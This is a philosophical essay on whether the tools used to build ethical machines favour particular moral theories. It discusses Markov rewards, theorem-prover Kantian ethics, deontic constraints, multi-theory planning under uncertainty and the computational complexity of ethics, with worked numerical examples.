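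Most deontologists don't need to reject any of Harsanyi's axioms, because his theorem is about which prospects are better, not which acts are right. Greaves separates utilitarianism into an account of welfare, a rule for adding it up, and the claim that we should maximise the result. Harsanyi argues only for the second. A surgeon can agree that it is better for five people to survive than one, and still refuse to kill one patient to save five. A consequentializer can't give this reply, because she has included the ban on killing in her ranking of prospects.

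A non-utilitarian can keep all four axioms. If we rank prospects only by the expected number of promises the agent will break, with fewer being better, the ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It isn't utilitarian, because it ignores what is good for people.

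## Do the methods used to build ethical machines favour some theories?

Many machines learn how to act by maximising a score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out acts in different situations and receives a number after each one, its reward. From these numbers it gradually learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every situation. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

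$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the act, $R$ gives the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and act.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) imagines a robot that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge, from which people sometimes fall into the river. Suppose that a delivery earns 10 points, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the trip takes 3 steps. Delivering the package without stopping is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ points. If stopping to rescue someone delays the delivery until step 8, the delivery is worth only 4.30, so the robot learns to let people drown. If a rescue at step 2 also earns 5 points, that adds 4.05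 for a total of 8.35, so the robot learns to rescue people.

According to Dargasz, designers who teach moral behaviour through rewards adopt a consequentialist framework, because rewards evaluate acts purely by their consequences. But in the standard model, a reward can depend on the act itself as well as the resulting situation. A designer can deduct points for a lie that has no further effects, just as a consequentializer can count the lie as part of the outcome. Dargasz also claims, more narrowly, that rewards can implement only theories we can consequentialize. This seems closer to the truth, but rewards can't capture everything a consequentializer can, because a consequentializer can rank whole worlds while a reward scores one step at a time.

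### Which theory seemed easiest to build?

People have found a natural fit between machines and each of the main families of moral theory. For consequentialism, Card and Smith point to the version on which people should follow whichever set of rules would have the best results. They treat a set of rules as a policy, and their formula is almost the one above, with the value of the world in place of the reward. But the formula doesn't restrict what the reward is for, so a policy that maximises obedience to the Ten Commandments fits it just as well.

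In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) argues that Kantian ethics is the most natural theory to automate, though not necessarily the best. She objects that a Markov decision process relies on the controversial assumption that ethical rewards can be added up. Her own program uses a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from axioms. She adds to it Kant's rule that people should act only on principles everyone could follow.

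Each principle consists of the circumstances, the act and the goal, as in "When I need cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." If everyone did this, lenders would stop making loans and the false promise would no longer achieve its goal, so the program prohibits the principle. The program also distinguishes lies from jokes. It assumes that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells, so a lie fails because its goal requires somebody to believe it, but a joke can still amuse people.

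Singh needed only about 100 lines of code on top of an existing library, but someone has to do a good deal of moral thinking before the program runs. A principle that lets only people called John Doe lie for money would pass the test, since lies by a few John Does wouldn't destroy everyone's trust. To block it, we have to decide that a person's name isn't a morally relevant circumstance, and Singh accepts that her program can't yet make that decision.

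*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) follows Linda Zagzebski's idea that we identify good people by admiring them and then learn from their traits. Its proposed learner treats someone as an exemplar after admiring her often enough, then watches what she does and generalises from it. If she is honest with Jack and with Jill, the learner infers that it should be honest with anyone.

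To automate admiration, Govindarajulu and colleagues have to define it. Roughly, their learner admires someone's act if it believes that the act has positive total utility and brings about nothing bad. Zagzebski's theory starts from admiration, but here admiration depends on a sum of utility over everybody. Govindarajulu and colleagues complain that nobody has shown how Hurka's account of virtue differs from formal versions of consequentialism, and one could make the same complaint about theirs. Their definition also, oddly, prevents the learner from admiring a firefighter who burns her hand while saving a family, because she has brought about something bad.

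The tool used to build an ethical machine largely determines which moral theory seems natural. An optimiser suits a theory that already contains a quantity to optimise, while a theorem prover suits one that already contains a general rule. A theory isn't true just because it is easy to implement with a particular tool.

Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, still matches consequentialism with rewards, deontology with constraints, and virtue ethics with starting assumptions that steer learning towards stable traits. But other researchers had already begun to combine these techniques. Dargasz describes work by Neufeld and colleagues, who give a reinforcement learner a supervisor that filters out acts its rules forbid. Another common approach commits to no theory and has people give feedback on the system's behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for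 RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that the moral behaviour this produces doesn't carry over to new environments, and that the system can't really justify its decisions beyond reporting that it maximised the reward.

### A duty to treat people alike

We can use a simple duty to test what rewards can express. Suppose a library uses a program to handle fines for late books. Ann and Ben each return a book one day late, for the same reason. The program may waive both fines or charge both, but it must not treat Ann and Ben differently.

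Write $A_w$ and $A_c$ for the rewards for waiving and charging Ann's fine, and $B_w$ and $B_c$ for the rewards in Ben's case.

| Policy | Verdict | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waive both fines | Permitted | $A_w + B_w$ |
| Charge both fines | Permitted | $A_c + B_c$ |
| Waive Ann's and charge Ben's | Wrong | $A_w + B_c$ |
| Charge Ann's and waive Ben's | Wrong | $A_c + B_w$ |

The permitted policies use the same four rewards as the wrong ones, so

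$$(A_w + B_w) + (A_c + B_c) = (A_w + B_c) + (A_c + B_w)$$

Suppose both permitted policies earn the highest possible total, $M$. The left side is then $2M$, so the totals for the wrong policies also add up to $2M$. Neither total can be more than $M$, so each is $M$. All four policies are therefore optimal, and a program that maximises reward may treat Ann and Ben differently. Discounting Ben's rewards doesn't help, because it changes both sides equally.

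In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues asked whether a reward that depends only on the current situation and act can pick out a set of acceptable policies, or reproduce a ranking of policies or of whole histories. In each case they found tasks that no such reward can capture. They also gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists.

The library's reward fails because it depends only on the fine the program is currently handling. We can repair it by adding a memory of the program's earlier decisions. Ben's case then becomes two situations, one in which the program has waived Ann's fine and one in which it has charged her. If the program's only reward is 1 point for treating Ben as it treated Ann, both permitted policies score 1 and both wrong policies score 0.

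The program can easily remember one fact about Ann. But suppose the library recognises 20 kinds of excuse and has to treat each kind consistently. For each kind, the program must record whether it has waived a fine, charged one or not yet encountered the excuse. There are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible records. A system that learned what to do about each record separately would need far too much practice. It would need much less if it learned to apply the same rule to every excuse, but designers can't assume that it will.

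A simpler solution is to reward only waiving. The program will then waive every fine and never do anything wrong. This reward doesn't reproduce the theory, since it ranks charging both people below waiving both, but that may not matter to the library. Getting a machine to comply with a duty is easier than designing a reward that represents everything the duty permits.

Whether a moral theory requires memory doesn't depend on whether it is deontological or consequentialist. A ban on lying may need no extra memory, because the current situation and act can be enough to tell whether the machine is saying something it takes to be false. Some consequentialist theories do need extra memory. Suppose we want to maximise the sum of the square roots of people's lifetime welfare, and Ann gets 4 units this year and 5 next year. Her life should add $\sqrt{9} = 3$ to the total, but taking the square root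 of each year's welfare separately would add about 4.24. If the reward for this year is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, the reward for next year has to be $\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{4} = 1$, and calculating that requires a record of Ann's welfare so far.

### When do preferences fit a reward?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues showed that this is true of exactly the preferences that satisfy the four axioms Harsanyi used and an axiom about time.

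Write $tA$ for a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $A$. If there is no discounting, the extra axiom requires an even chance of $tA$ or $B$ to be exactly as good as an even chance of $tB$ or $A$. In terms of utility,

$$u(tA) + u(B) = u(tB) + u(A)$$

and therefore

$$u(tA) - u(A) = u(tB) - u(B)$$

So step $t$ adds the same amount of utility whatever comes after it, and we can use that amount as its reward.

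Promises seem to violate this axiom. Let $t$ be the step of promising to water a neighbour's plants, $A$ a week in which you water them, and $B$ a week in which you don't. Making the promise does no harm if you then water the plants, but it makes things worse if you don't. We can satisfy the axiom by describing $B$ as a week in which you break a promise, but that description has to include something from the week before. So anyone who accepts Harsanyi's axioms can still reject rewards that ignore the past.

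Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) examined further limits in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. A modal task concerns what could happen as well as what does happen. For example, a care robot might have to ensure that Ann can always leave her house, even if she never wants to. A designer who knows the house can deduct points for locking the front door, but in another house the robot might trap her by blocking a corridor. So a reward that only lists bad situations has to change from house to house, although the duty stays the same.

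Using several rewards removes some of these limits. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that a list of rewards can pick out almost any set of policies that don't involve chance. In the library example, one reward could give 1 point for waiving Ann's fine and −1 for waiving Ben's, and a second could do the opposite. If both totals must be at least 0, the only policies without chance that pass are the two consistent ones, and the program needs no memory. But a program that tossed a separate coin for each person would also pass, because both expected totals would be 0, and it would treat Ann and Ben differently half the time.

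This solution also replaces maximising with minimum scores. In 2024, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying what a learning system should do. They concluded that none was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Several reasons and one number

Even a reward that produces the right policy may leave out part of a moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish claims about what is right or wrong, what is good or bad, what is a reason for or against an act, and whether someone's response to a situation is fitting. They ask which of these a reward could represent.

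They don't think a reward can represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees and rightness doesn't. They suggest instead that an act is right, relative to a reward function, if it is part of the best policy. An act with a positive reward can therefore be wrong. For example, the best policy may avoid a shortcut that earns 3 points but makes a later reward of 10 impossible.

That leaves goodness and reasons, but a single number represents these badly too. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy. If we score the discomfort at −2 and the health benefits at 5, the total is 3. A small pleasure with no drawbacks could also score 3, so the total doesn't show whether an action has drawbacks. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that we can always assign numbers to reasons of different kinds, such as promises and harms, and add them up.

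The missing reasons can matter even when the total leads to the right act. Abe was right to break his promise to a friend to pull a child out of a pond, but he should still apologise because he had promised. A machine that has learned only that saving the child scores highest has no basis for apologising. Its designers may have recorded how they calculated the score, but a system that learns only from totals has no access to that record.

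Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three earlier systems. In the first, which Abel and others presented in 2016, a machine isn't told whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking scores 1 point if baking is ethical, killing scores 3 points if killing is ethical, and the machine can ask someone before it acts. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a wrong guess scores nothing and asking loses no points, the expected scores are 0.5 for baking, 1.5 for killing and 2 for asking first. So the machine learns to ask, but Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the answer is "kill", killing is the right act by the machine's own moral standard. The method maximises whatever the reward measures, and any moral content has to come from whoever supplies the reward.

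Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) taught the video game character Pac-Man to avoid eating ghosts, although eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. They used demonstrations of good behaviour to estimate a second set of rewards, in which eating a ghost had a weight of about −0.97. One policy maximised the game score, another maximised the estimated rewards, and a program chose between them at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the estimated rewards mix playing well with behaving well, so there is no separate moral standard for calling any act right. This objection may be too strict, because we can still judge Pac-Man by the simple rule against eating ghosts, even if no part of the system represents that rule separately.

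They prefer a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values in a fixed lexical order. Separate rewards at least let a designer say in which respect an act is good. But a fixed order can't reflect that saving a child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend, while a serious promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child. The machine's own goals also count as one of the values and can rank above some of the moral ones, in which case the machine will sometimes put its task ahead of them.

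### Putting rules around the reward

A penalty can also fail to act like a prohibition. Suppose the delivery robot loses 100 points whenever it pushes someone off the bridge, and pushing one person now would prevent it from pushing two people later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it will push the first person if the later pushes are at most six steps away. At seven steps it will refrain, but only because discounting reduces the two later pushes to $2 \times 0.9^7$, or about 0.96 of a push today. A deontologist who thinks that Abe should keep today's promise, even if this leads him to break two later ones, would presumably forbid the push in both cases.

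The usual alternative is to rule out some policies and maximise the reward among the rest. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, imagine a home-care robot that earns rewards for quickly helping someone with medication, a shower and breakfast. The fastest order might be socially wrong, because breakfast usually comes after the shower, and the medication comes after breakfast except on fasting days. They therefore leave the mission's reward unchanged and state the norms in a logic of obligation. A norm can include a probability, such as at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without meeting a hazard on the way.

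Makarova and Abbas's method starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. It then revises the act in one situation at a time, choosing the act that is best for the mission among those that leave a high enough chance of complying with the norm. They show that, without random exploration, this leads to a policy that no single permitted change can improve, though it may not be the best policy overall.

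To see why, suppose a robot passes two junctions and can take a fast route at each, with a 10% risk of meeting a hazard each time. Taking both leaves an 81% chance of avoiding hazards, which breaks the 85% rule. The fast route saves 1 minute at the first junction and 5 at the second. A robot that takes only the first fast route should switch to the second, but it can't do so by changing one choice at a time. Adding the second fast route breaks the rule, and giving up the first makes the trip slower.

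The method got stuck this way in a test on a small grid with an 85% rule. Makarova and Abbas then let it sometimes pick a permitted act at random, and at the best setting, 42 out of 100 runs found the best policy. Here the constraint was easy to state but made the best policy harder to find. When a mission has no constraint, its policy can be improved one situation at a time until it is optimal.

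The constraint also involves some maximising. In the logic that Makarova and Abbas use, an agent ought to do something if every optimal act involves doing it, and an act is optimal if it has the highest expected utility. The norm therefore corresponds to a second, hidden reward, and the robot chooses the policy that best achieves its mission from among those that maximise the hidden reward. Makarova and Abbas never have to write this reward down, and they suspect that for some norms no reward that scores one step at a time would work. Rewarding whole histories instead might need unlimited memory.

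### Reasons and rival theories

Dargasz hopes to avoid choosing between consequentialism and deontology by building a robot around reasons. Its rules connect facts to duties. If someone is in the water, the robot has a duty to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it has a duty not to push them off. An order of priority settles conflicts between duties. The robot learns how to rescue people through ordinary reinforcement learning. To enforce the ban on pushing, Dargasz suggests a filter that blocks acts that would break it.

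The robot also learns its reasons from a moral judge. If it ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it what reason it had to stop, and the robot adds a rule. If it puts the wrong duty first, the judge can correct the order. In Dargasz's prototype the judge is a simple rule-based program, but in practice it could be a group of people affected by the system. They wouldn't have to agree on a moral theory, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that a drowning person is a reason to stop.

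They might soon disagree. Dargasz notes that our intuitions about the bridge depend on how likely the robot is to push someone off, how badly that would hurt them, and how likely the robot is to save the other person in time. If rescue always has priority, the robot will push past someone on the bridge for a 1% chance of saving a life. A utilitarian could add separate rules for different probabilities, but she would need a great many. Simple rules with a fixed order therefore suit theories that rank duties the same way in every case, much as rewards suit theories that add things up.

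*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) represents several moral theories, each with its own kind of score. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits for his next delivery, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the next two hours, and so a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

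If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing, so a utilitarian favours stealing. An absolute ban on breaking the law forbids stealing without using numbers, because it marks a policy as a violation if there is any chance that Hal will break the law. Designers can rank one theory above the other, and the higher-ranked theory then determines the choice.

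If they rank the theories equally, the planner checks each possible outcome for regret. A supporter of a theory has grounds for regret if another policy could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standard and was also expected to do better. The planner adds up the probability of regret over the theories and selects the policy with the lowest total. If Hal's only choices are to steal now or keep waiting, a utilitarian regrets waiting if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. A supporter of the ban regrets stealing in every outcome, so with probability 1. The planner therefore selects waiting.

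Ranking the theories equally doesn't give them equal influence, because under an absolute ban a forbidden act is wrong however things turn out, while a utilitarian regrets a bad choice only when it ends badly. Kolker and colleagues also assume moral worth is additive, in a certain sense, as a plan unfolds. Their framework may not suit someone who thinks a crime and its punishment are better together than the crime alone, unless the planner keeps a record of the crime.

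### When the right answer takes too long

A theory that we can express perfectly may still be too hard for any machine to apply. Jakob Stenseke's *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024) examines how the time and memory needed to solve ethical problems grow as the problems get bigger. Stenseke looked at problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that most of them become intractable in some way.

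Suppose a charity wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed budget, and must choose which of 40 projects to fund. There are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checks a billion a second would take about 18 minutes to check them all. With 80 projects, it would take about 38 million years. Better methods can solve many such problems quickly, but no known method is fast in every case. Being able to write the utilitarian's instruction in one line doesn't shorten the search.

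Deontologists can face the same difficulty. Checking whether one act is on a list of forbidden acts is quick. But suppose 80 yes-or-no decisions have to satisfy a large set of rules, such as "if you help Ann, you must also help Ben or tell Carl". Again, nobody knows a method that is always fast for finding out whether any combination of decisions obeys all the rules. A learner that copies virtuous people avoids this search if somebody has already shown it what to do in a similar case. Otherwise, it must work out what virtuous people would do, and they might find the problem just as hard.

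A machine can stop at an answer that is good enough, but some theories allow this more easily than others. If the charity's computer finds a combination that does 99% as much good as the best one, a utilitarian loses very little, though she may still have to call the choice wrong. Someone with absolute duties can't accept a plan that satisfies 99 rules out of 100 as easily if the remaining rule forbids killing. But if all her rules are prohibitions, she has an easy option that the utilitarian lacks, because a machine that does nothing will satisfy every rule without any calculation.
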